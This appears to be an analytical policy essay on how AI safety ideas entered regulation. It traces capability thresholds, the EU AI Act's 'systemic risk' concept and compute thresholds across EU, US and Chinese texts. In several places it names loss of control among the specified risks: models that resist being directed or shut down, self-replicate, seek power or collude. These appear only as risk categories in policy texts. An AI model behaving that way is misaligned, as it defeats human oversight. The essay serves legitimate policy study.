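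The change of president offers rough evidence of which ideas depended on which supporters. Concern about cyber attacks remained after Biden's officials left, while deception of human overseers dropped out of the federal criterion. This would fit if security agencies wanted cyber tests for their own reasons and the deception item had depended more on people close to AI safety research. But models' cyber abilities had also improved by 2026, which alone could have made them the priority.

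### The proposal for Chinese emergency planning

Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose using capability thresholds in the first two phases. Developers would announce in advance which capabilities they will test for and what they will do at each threshold, and regular testing would then provide early warning.

Chinese officials have adopted part of this. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. TC260, a national standards committee, has published non-binding guidance that names both weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks. But when the proposal appeared in June 2026, Chinese regulators did not require developers to test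 for catastrophic risks or to maintain policies with capability thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, citing a 2025 standard with numerical limits for testing generative AI as proof that regulators are willing to impose capability-based rules. The standard seems to be weak evidence for that, because it covers matters such as content safety, discrimination and reliability. Testing a model for discriminatory answers doesn't measure whether it can help build a weapon.

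A better precedent is a November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute. It tested 15 models that write code and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often non-professionals could use them to produce complete attack code. The report is not a rule, but it referred to risk frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers, so the institute knew of the foreign approach. In Gilardi's terms, this suggests diffusion and not only convergence.

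### How much the tests reveal about harm

All these policies rely on tests of what models can do, and critics object that such tests are weak evidence of real harm. To use invented numbers, suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a model doubles that chance. The expected number of successes rises by 0.02 a year, from 0.02 to 0.04. If safeguards prevent 90% of the groups from getting the model's help, the increase is only 0.002. An uplift study could detect the doubling, but it would not measure how many groups are trying, how likely they were to succeed anyway, or how well the safeguards work in practice.

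Governments began to act when there was little evidence on these other quantities. In its 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence about the marginal risk of openly available models (the risk they add to what already exists) to justify restricting them. It still wanted the government to keep that option for future models and to gather better evidence. SB 53 partly addresses marginal risk by excluding harm from information that was already publicly available in a substantially similar form.

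Koessler and colleagues accept that capability is only a proxy for risk but argue that direct estimates of risk are even less reliable. Aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure happen no more than once in a billion flight hours because they have long experience of aircraft, and nobody has comparable data on AI and biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding first how much risk is acceptable, using that to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the thresholds when making decisions. This is sensible, but no company appeared to have taken the first step by stating what likelihood of harm it would accept.

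Tests can also understate the danger. The UK government's discussion paper noted that researchers and users often find capabilities that testing before release had missed. Better prompts or tools can make a model more capable at little cost, so a low score shows only that the testers did not find the capability with the methods they tried. This strengthens the case for acting before there is proof of harm and makes passing a test a weaker reason to trust a model.

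A different complaint is that outsiders can't tell when a company has crossed its own threshold. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently. He proposes testing for the smaller skills a model would need first, using a list agreed through standards bodies. The American benchmark of 2026 may be more precise, but it is classified, so the public can't check it either.

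The lists may also direct attention to the wrong harms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that thresholds based on advanced capabilities neglect large-scale discrimination and damage to democratic norms. The 2023 list left out harms that depend mainly on how society uses AI, and harms from models that do important tasks badly, on the grounds that other methods suited these better. That reasoning answers the objection to the tests, but not the objection to laws and policies that rely on the tests alone.

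OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, shows why the omission matters. China's cybersecurity response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state enterprises and government agencies over data security. These restrictions did not depend on the agent reaching any dangerous capability threshold.

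## Systemic risk, a term from finance and platform law with new content

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Financial regulators used that term decades before anyone applied it to language models, so its presence in the Act is almost no evidence of AI safety research's influence. The content that legislators and later drafters gave the term is better evidence.

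### From bank runs to online platforms

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down because its parts depend on each other. If one bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some of them may fail too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the term's entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990 and says it became firmly established in EU law after the 2008 financial crisis. A 2010 EU regulation defines it as the danger of a financial disruption "with the potential to have serious negative consequences" for the single market and the wider economy.

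A 2003 OECD report used the term "systemic risk" more broadly. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes the report as covering risks to any system society depends on, such as health, transport or telecommunications. The report warned that closer connections give accidents and diseases more ways to spread. Carey's own example is international aviation, which brings help to disasters sooner but also spread COVID-19.

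The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 uses the term without defining it. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health and minors, and gender-based violence.

Carey argues that the AI Act departs from the financial meaning of systemic risk. A financial crisis spreads through connections inside the financial system, whereas many risks from general-purpose models come from how the models interact with society. A model can weaken trust in elections without causing any other model to fail. Carey also points out that financial crises are well documented, while the risks from these models are still largely speculative.

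The Digital Services Act had already largely moved the term away from meaning the breakdown of a system, since it counts damage to an election as a systemic risk even if the platform keeps working. The AI Act then tied the term to the most advanced technology, whereas the older law covers any platform with enough users, however simple its software.

### The compromise of November 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft sorted AI systems largely by their intended use, which suits a medical device better than a model with many unrelated uses. The Council, which represents the member states, added rules for "general purpose AI systems" that could end up in high-risk uses. The European Parliament added rules for "foundation models", which would apply before anyone built the model into a product.

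The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023) sets out a compromise that the Council's Spanish Presidency sent to member states on 28 November 2023, to discuss before negotiations with the Parliament on 6 December. Developers of all general-purpose models would have limited duties, such as providing technical documentation. Developers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyber attacks. The note built on earlier papers, so it may not be the first draft to use the term.

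Its definition differs from the one that legislators adopted in Article 3(65):

| | Presidency note, November 2023 | Final Act, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the risk | Specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | The same |
| Effect | "potential to cause serious negative impact" | "significant impact on the Union market", through reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
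| What is at stake | Products, capital, services and society as a whole, including national security, public policy and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Spread | No condition | Can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build on the model |

The note's wording resembles the 2010 financial definition, which also has "with the potential to" followed by "serious negative". The final wording is closer to platform law. Hacker and colleagues describe the platforms' duty as assessing "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, and the AI Act uses the same phrase with "reasonably" added. These are ordinary legal words, so the match would be weak evidence by itself, but the note also includes two draft recitals (explanatory paragraphs) on how the AI Act fits with the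 Digital Services Act, so the drafters certainly had that law in mind.

A third resemblance is in how both versions of the Act define high-impact capabilities, as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The UK government had used the same phrase to define frontier AI for its summit a few weeks earlier. The EU avoided the word "frontier" in its definition but adopted much the same test for which models qualified.

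### What happened to the 10,000 business users

Under the note, a model could qualify as having systemic risk through its capabilities, its reach, or a decision of the planned AI Office. The note presumed high-impact capabilities above a compute threshold ten times the final one, and a significant effect on the market once a model was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could therefore qualify through reach alone, which contradicted the note's own definition of a model with systemic risk, because that definition required high-impact capabilities.

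In the final Act, reach alone no longer triggers the duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The figure of 10,000 remains in an annex, among the criteria the Commission must consider in that decision.

Under the note, a company selling a cheap, unremarkable writing assistant to 12,000 European businesses would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks. The final Act imposes no such duty unless the Commission designates the model.

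Part of the earlier rule remains in the preamble, where Recital 111 describes a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, cites this recital as one reason to think that the Commission can take reach into account.

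Their main concern is bias. If a chatbot tends to argue against AI regulation, its effect on one user may be trivial, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the chatbot isn't especially capable. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think such harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". They propose that providers above a certain size report their monthly user numbers.

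The obstacle is the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings and reluctantly conclude that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. To use invented numbers, suppose biased answers do 100 units of harm a year with both an older model and the newest one, while help with weapons does an expected 1 unit with the older model and 10 with the newest. Only the weapons risk is systemic on this reading, although bias does ten times as much harm with the newest model.

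Hacker and colleagues consider this a conceptual error, citing "nudification", in which people use image models well behind the frontier to make fake sexual images of real people. The criticism is persuasive if systemic risk is supposed to mean large-scale harm to society. It is weaker if legislators mainly wanted to identify models that posed new dangers, in which case their mistake was choosing a term that already had a broader meaning.

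### How the safety risks got in

The Presidency's note named very few dangers. Its proposed articles didn't mention weapons, self-replication or loss of control, and left "the type and nature of the systemic risks" to be identified in future codes of practice.

The final Act is much more specific. The European Commission's *Recital 110* reproduces the paragraph of the preamble that gives examples. It starts with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Several of these could have come from the Digital Services Act. It then turns to risks that "international approaches have so far identified", which include:

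- misuse, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent";
- lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

Self-replication and alignment stand out because they come mainly from AI safety research. But the recital's immediate source was probably another government document. Although the recital doesn't name the international approaches it refers to, its wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October 2023, including the odd phrase "an entire domain activity". If researchers influenced this passage, it was probably by influencing the G7 or the texts it drew on.

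The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, made the safety risks more prominent. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET notes that providers must always assess these four.

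The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of risky capabilities covers eight of the nine in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, omitting political strategy. The Code also lists tendencies, such as seeking power or colluding with other models, which the 2023 American definition left out.

### What the Code requires and what it leaves to providers

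*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks found in 86 academic documents, selected from 1,781, into 13 categories. The table shows where each category appears in the Code.

| Category in the taxonomy | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|
| Control | Specified, as loss of control |
| Warfare (mainly weapons of mass destruction) | Specified |
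| Security | Cyber attacks are specified; arms races and geopolitical instability don't appear |
| Information | Manipulation is specified; false content is an example to consider |
| Democracy | An example to consider, also mentioned under manipulation |
| Discrimination, environment, harms to non-humans, concentration of power | Examples to consider |
| Fundamental rights | One of five broad types of risk, but not a specified risk |
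| Economy | "Economic security" is an example to consider; unemployment and inequality don't appear |
| Irreversible change | Not a separate risk, but being hard to reverse helps to make a risk systemic |
| Governance failures | Don't appear |

Providers have to draw on the examples when they compile their own list of possible risks. Each provider then has considerable discretion over whether a risk such as discrimination counts as a systemic risk of its model, but it has no such discretion over cyber offence.

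Drafters and stakeholders disagreed about where this boundary should be. The third draft put fundamental rights in a group of risks "for potential consideration", which Carey considers a demotion. Hacker and colleagues call the final version a compromise because it restores fundamental rights as a type of risk but barely mentions them among the four specified risks. They doubt that providers will give other risks much attention.

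The taxonomy cannot explain how the term got into the Act, because Uuk and colleagues took their definition from the Act and wrote partly to inform the guidance on it. The taxonomy may have influenced the Code, however. Both include the welfare of non-humans, which few legislators would think of when regulating AI, so the Code's drafters may well have known the taxonomy or the literature behind it. The survey is also poor evidence of what academics mean by "systemic", because its search terms included "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm" and so were bound to find work on loss of control, whether or not that work used the word "systemic".

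### Two explanations for the choice of term

AI safety ideas may have entered the Act under "systemic risk" because the term was already in EU law, and few legislators would have wanted to regulate "existential risk". Alternatively, legislators may have extended platform law to a new technology and decided later which dangers it should cover.

The best evidence for the first explanation would be a letter or draft, written before the note, in which someone proposed "systemic risk" as a name for loss of control or weapons risks. Evidence that officials already had a list of such dangers when they chose the term would also help. Early drafts that adapted articles of the Digital Services Act would support the second explanation, as would records showing that officials chose the term to keep the two laws consistent.

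The public texts support the second explanation better, at least for the term itself. The note set a trigger based on the number of users, as platform law does, and listed almost no dangers. Under one of its draft recitals, very large platforms that build in a general-purpose model would be presumed to meet their AI Act duties by managing risks under the Digital Services Act, unless "significant systemic risks" not covered by that law emerged. This makes sense only if the drafters thought the two kinds of systemic risk overlapped. The final Act contains the same presumption.

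However, platform law doesn't explain the capability test, which was also in the note. The drafters wrote that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when it is developed and released. This is close to the argument in the white paper on frontier AI regulation that developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The drafters may have got the idea from the paper, from the summit or from seeing that ChatGPT had surprised its developers.

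Drafters probably took the name and the duty to assess and mitigate risks from existing EU law, and the test for which models to cover from the debate about frontier AI. The detailed safety risks came later, through the recital and the Code. Nothing in these texts suggests that anyone chose the term to disguise a safety agenda. But an advocate who wanted to do that would have had good reason to keep the list of dangers out of the early drafts, so the negotiators' correspondence would be much better evidence than the drafts.

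### Whether the category is too open

Carey argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, meaning that lawmakers didn't know what the risks were and turned their ignorance into a legal category. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by what the best models can do at the time. Its compute threshold is numerical but doesn't specify which harm the law is meant to prevent.

He compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the rules because catching only the large fish left a breeding stock less likely to produce large fish. The EU had written into law a scientific assumption that turned out to be doubtful. Legislators had even less science to rely on when they regulated general-purpose models.

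Carey's second complaint is that the Act leaves the companies that create systemic risk to define it. Developers took part in the consultation on the Code and carry out the risk assessments themselves. He expects them to favour risks they can measure with technical tests over risks to fundamental rights. He also sees a gap further down the value chain, where a company that builds a product on a model with systemic risk has few duties of its own unless the product falls into a high-risk category.

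The final Code weakens Carey's claim about delegation, which he made about an earlier draft. Independent experts wrote the text, and a provider that follows it cannot drop loss of control or weapons from its assessment. His point holds better for risks outside the four the Code specifies. Companies also help decide how much risk is acceptable, since they set their own acceptance criteria under the Code.

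The main argument for an open category is that the EU had just seen a more rigid one fail. The Commission's original draft was less than two years old when ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add a new set of rules during negotiations. A fixed list of dangers from 2023 could have become outdated just as quickly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission must adjust the compute threshold when technological developments require it, which is easier than passing a new law. The editors' preface to the study by Röttger and colleagues likewise argues that these questions need "a certain degree of flexibility" because there is no clear scientific consensus. Supporters of the Code add that it supplies the missing detail, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits it with turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards.

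Flexibility also has a drawback, because the standard moves whenever a better model appears. Hacker and colleagues warn that a model could then lose its systemic-risk status even if it remained as widely used and as dangerous as before. They would separate two questions that the Act combines. The law would define systemic risk broadly, by its effects on society, and then state which developers have extra duties, using thresholds such as compute, test results or company size. Legislators could still exempt small companies, but they would have to defend this as a choice about regulatory burden and could no longer imply that only the most advanced models pose systemic risks.

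## Compute thresholds in papers, orders and laws

Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all used training compute to decide which AI developers would get extra duties. A developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model has to notify a regulator, test the model or publish how it manages the risks. The figures are easy to trace from one text to the next, but the reasons for choosing them are much harder to find.

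### The case for compute

Regulators who want to act before a model causes harm need something they can measure early. Developers can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, when someone may already have stolen it. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the training compute before they start.

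The fullest defence of the idea comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Both worked at GovAI, whose researchers had led the white paper on frontier AI regulation. Besides early measurement, they list several advantages:

- Compute is cheap to calculate.
- A cloud provider can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.
- It rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.
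- It is hard to game. A developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular test without changing much else, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a worse model.

The main argument for compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk. It rests on *scaling laws*, measured relationships in which a model's error in predicting its data (its loss) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them. None of these links is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

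The connection between compute and risk weakens quickly when it runs through several steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.9 between compute and loss (ignoring the sign), 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.5 between capability and risk. If the relationships are linear and each step depends only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so compute accounts for about 13% of the variation in risk (0.36 squared). That could help a regulator choose which models to examine first, but the regulator could infer little from compute about how dangerous any one model is.

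### How to count to 10²⁵

Compute thresholds also depended on work measuring training compute that was only a few years old. Heim and Koessler use data and methods published in 2022 by Sevilla and colleagues, and others from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train notable models. Heim and Koessler report that this compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

One method is the formula of six times parameters (N) times training tokens (D), usually written C ≈ 6ND. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about

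6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same model would need 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. A developer would more likely increase both parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.2, to 316 billion and 53 trillion.

The other method counts chip time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or about 4,100 chips for three months, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Using a rental price for newer chips that they admit is optimistic, they estimate a cost of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. These estimates cover only the final training run and exclude staff.

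They acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but argue that the details hardly matter when the largest runs grow fourfold a year. This is convincing for a model far above the threshold, but a company with a model just below it has good reason to choose the method that gives the lower number.

### The sequence of figures

Belfield credits the white paper and *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, both from 2023, with the approach of scrutinizing models more closely if they used more compute. The white paper had suggested a very large amount of compute as one way to approximate its definition, and officials then had to put a number in a legal text.

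The American figures come from *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath. The table also includes 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

| Date | Text | Threshold in FLOP | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reporting to the government |
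| 28 November 2023 | EU Presidency's note | 10²⁶ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk |
| December 2023 | EU compromise proposal | 10²⁵ | The same |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The same, now in law |
| January 2025 (in force) | US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology | 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for biological data; also 10²³ | A ban on certain investments above the first two figures, notification above the third |
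| July 2025 | European Commission's guidelines | 10²³ | An indication that a model is general-purpose |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety and reporting duties |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote that 10²⁶ had "emerged as a standard". A shared round number is weak evidence of copying, but the dates make copying more likely. The Presidency's note came 29 days after Biden's order, and its drafters almost certainly knew of the order, which was the most prominent AI regulation of that autumn. They did not copy its wording, since the order's threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations" and the note's covers only floating-point operations. If an earlier research paper used the same figure, the American drafters could have taken it from there, but that would not explain why they chose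 it.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that the EU and the United States adopted different figures without explaining either. They do quote the European Commission's reason for using a threshold, which is that the capabilities of models above it are "not yet well enough understood". That reason would also have supported the US figure of 10²⁶, perhaps better, because nobody had yet studied a model that large.

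The order's lower threshold for biology went beyond what the research could support. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological models. Researchers know little about scaling laws in that field, and specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover many developers. Officials may have wanted some threshold for biology because they were already worried about biological weapons.

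### Why the EU moved from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵

The lower figure, 10²⁵, appears in a *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name dates it to 6 December. This draft drops the Presidency's test of 10,000 business users but keeps a cross-reference to it. It lets the AI Office designate a model whose capabilities or impact are "equivalent to those of points a) and b)". Point (b) was the business-user test in the Council of the European Union's version of 28 November, but in the December draft it is the rule on designation itself. The leftover reference shows that the December text descends from the November one or a close relative, so the drafters changed an existing figure and did not arrive at 10²⁵ independently.

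Lowering the EU threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP decided whether the law's strictest duties would apply to any model then in use. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, twice the final threshold and a fifth of the earlier one. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP. They found a few more that were above that level by estimate, and none officially reported at 10²⁶.

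Negotiators may have lowered the figure to catch GPT-4. Estimates made later can't show what they believed at the time, but a statement from that week suggests that people following the negotiations already thought GPT-4 was above 10²⁵. On 9 December the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, citing a study by the think tank The Future Society, called the new figure too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker, 2023).

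However, the November draft would probably have covered GPT-4 too, since OpenAI probably had 10,000 business users in the EU. Without the test of reach, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have left GPT-4 out unless the Commission designated it. Negotiators may have accepted the lower figure in exchange for dropping that test. This would suit both negotiators who wanted to spare cheap, widely used models and those who insisted on covering the market leader.

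The drafters may also have been correcting an inconsistency. Both drafts define high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so the best existing model has them by definition, yet no existing model met the numerical threshold for presuming them. Or the drafters may have become more worried about the dangers, since the December draft also contains the recital about weapons, self-replication and loss of control that the final Act kept.

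The article that sets the threshold doesn't explain the figure in either draft. The December text marks its changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal v2", which offers a way to check the possible explanations. If an intermediate version already had 10²⁵ but kept the test of reach, the lower figure was probably not a concession in exchange for dropping that test. If both changes appeared together, an exchange is more plausible, though only the negotiators' correspondence could show that anyone proposed it.

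### Whether opponents dispute the number or the idea

If the idea of compute thresholds has been accepted, opponents should argue more about where to set them than about whether to have them. People who want a speed limit of 60 instead of 50 have accepted that there will be a limit. If companies and their lobbyists mainly wanted to get rid of the thresholds, that would be evidence against acceptance.

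An unsigned lobbying paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is the best case for the test. It supports compute as "an imperfect quantitative proxy indicator for now" and recommends raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the German parliament's lobbying register (Deutscher Bundestag, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary submitted the paper and sent it to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025.

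Microsoft argued that the 10²⁵ threshold covered a broader range of less capable models than the legislators had intended. It also said that the amount of training data was a less reliable measure than compute, because quality matters more than volume, and that the amount of investment was even further removed from what a model can do. Microsoft seems to have accepted the concept of a compute threshold and objected only to the figure.

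Microsoft's request for 10²⁶ may also have been tactical. By June 2025 the Act was in force, and the Commission could raise the figure by a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers that a law gives it, whereas abolishing the threshold would have required new legislation. Even a company that considered compute worthless would therefore have had good reason to ask for the higher figure. The AI Office had also asked companies whether compute was "currently the best metric", so Microsoft was partly answering a question already worded in favour of compute.

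Microsoft's other requests fit this reading. It called capability tests the best metric but wanted them only as an optional alternative. It asked the AI Office not to count compute used to make synthetic training data, and not to add a base model's compute to the compute used by a company modifying it. Each request would have reduced the number of models subject to duties, or made that number easier to reduce. None would have required Microsoft to give anything up, so by Jacobs's reasoning about sacrifice they are weak evidence of what the company believed. Microsoft was also never a clear opponent of the concept, since one of its employees had co-written the white paper.

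Other objections are divided:

- *About the level.* In *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, the German industry federation BDI asked for "revising the thresholds for systemic risk". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point", as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report. Hacker had wanted a lower figure in 2023.
- *About the concept.* BSA (2025), a software industry association, objected that a rigid threshold based on compute creates legal uncertainty and may misidentify which companies the law covers. It was criticising the Commission's draft guidelines, so its target may not have been the 10²⁵ figure. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the threshold in SB 53 "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also object to FLOP as a measure.
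- *About the whole law.* Meta's German subsidiary asked for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to its register entry from the Deutscher Bundestag (2026). A pause would suspend the threshold's effects without requiring anyone to argue about it.

The prediction is therefore only partly right. Several critics still reject the measure itself, and those who dispute its level mostly want something a regulator could grant.

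Decisions by officials who were free to choose another measure are better evidence. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He may have objected less to the definition because it carried different duties, but the legislature had a year to find another definition. The US Treasury had little reason to please AI safety researchers when it restricted investment in China, yet it also used compute. Both cases suggest that officials find compute useful for writing rules, whether or not they believe it tracks catastrophic risk.

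Colorado, Utah and Texas regulated AI by its uses rather than by compute. Their laws are weak evidence against the concept of compute thresholds, because they cover matters such as decisions about jobs, loans and health care, for which even Heim and Koessler would not use compute.

### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known academic criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She therefore considered fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

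She argues in part that a model can become more capable without more training compute. A developer can let it reason for longer before it answers, have it produce many answers and select the best, or connect it to a source of documents. Others have added *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and gets similar capabilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning can also change what a model does, using less than 1% of the original training compute.

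Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and then made improvements equivalent to a fivefold increase, the model would perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act counts compute used for fine-tuning, but if that were 1% of the original amount, it would add only 8 × 10²² FLOP and the model would stay below the threshold.

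Defenders of compute thresholds argue that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. In their view, compute should be a first filter that selects models for closer examination, and that examination should decide which safeguards a model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full risk assessment. Koessler and colleagues also treat compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different functions. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations can present arguments that it poses no systemic risk.

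This answers only half of the objection. The examination can correct the filter's mistake if it selects a harmless model, at some cost to the developer, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be examined. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but first it has to find out that the model is dangerous. The defence therefore depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected this because they thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with far more compute.

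They wrote shortly before companies started selling models that reason at length before answering, which made compute used after the main training run more important. They had allowed for such a change but expected it to be gradual. Hooker's warning about fixed numbers now looks stronger than it did in 2024. Her criticism is less persuasive as a reason to have no threshold at all, because the alternatives are harder to use early on. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before it is released.

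Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise a separate concern that thresholds may change how companies train models. A developer might stop training just short of the threshold and release a model that makes more errors than it would have with further training. A company competing to have the best model would sacrifice too much quality just to avoid some paperwork, so the incentive is more realistic for companies some way behind the leaders.

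### The dispute over updating the EU threshold

Even supporters of compute thresholds expect the figures to change, but they have reasons to move them in either direction. One reason to lower a threshold is that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring smaller companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. They would also raise the threshold if models above it proved safe.

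The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a 2024 paper interprets this to mean that the compute threshold has to change as those models improve. The paper placed the frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations. If compute had kept growing fourfold a year, the range two years later would have been 16 times higher, from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷. If the threshold stayed the same, it would then cover many models well behind the leading ones it was meant to identify.

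*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 9 April that tens of models were expected to exceed the EU's 10²⁵ compute threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so, and enforcement was due to begin in August. Bertuzzi presented the dispute as a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies legal predictability.

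The governments gave up some control over updates to the threshold in 2023. In its note, the Presidency proposed that the Commission make these updates through implementing acts, which give member states a larger role, and it intended to insist on them. The December draft and the final Act use delegated acts instead.

In July 2024, raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as Microsoft had asked, would have removed every officially reported model from the category. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, so the same change would then remove only about half. Any fixed threshold covers more models each year, and the paper forecasts that the yearly increase will itself grow.

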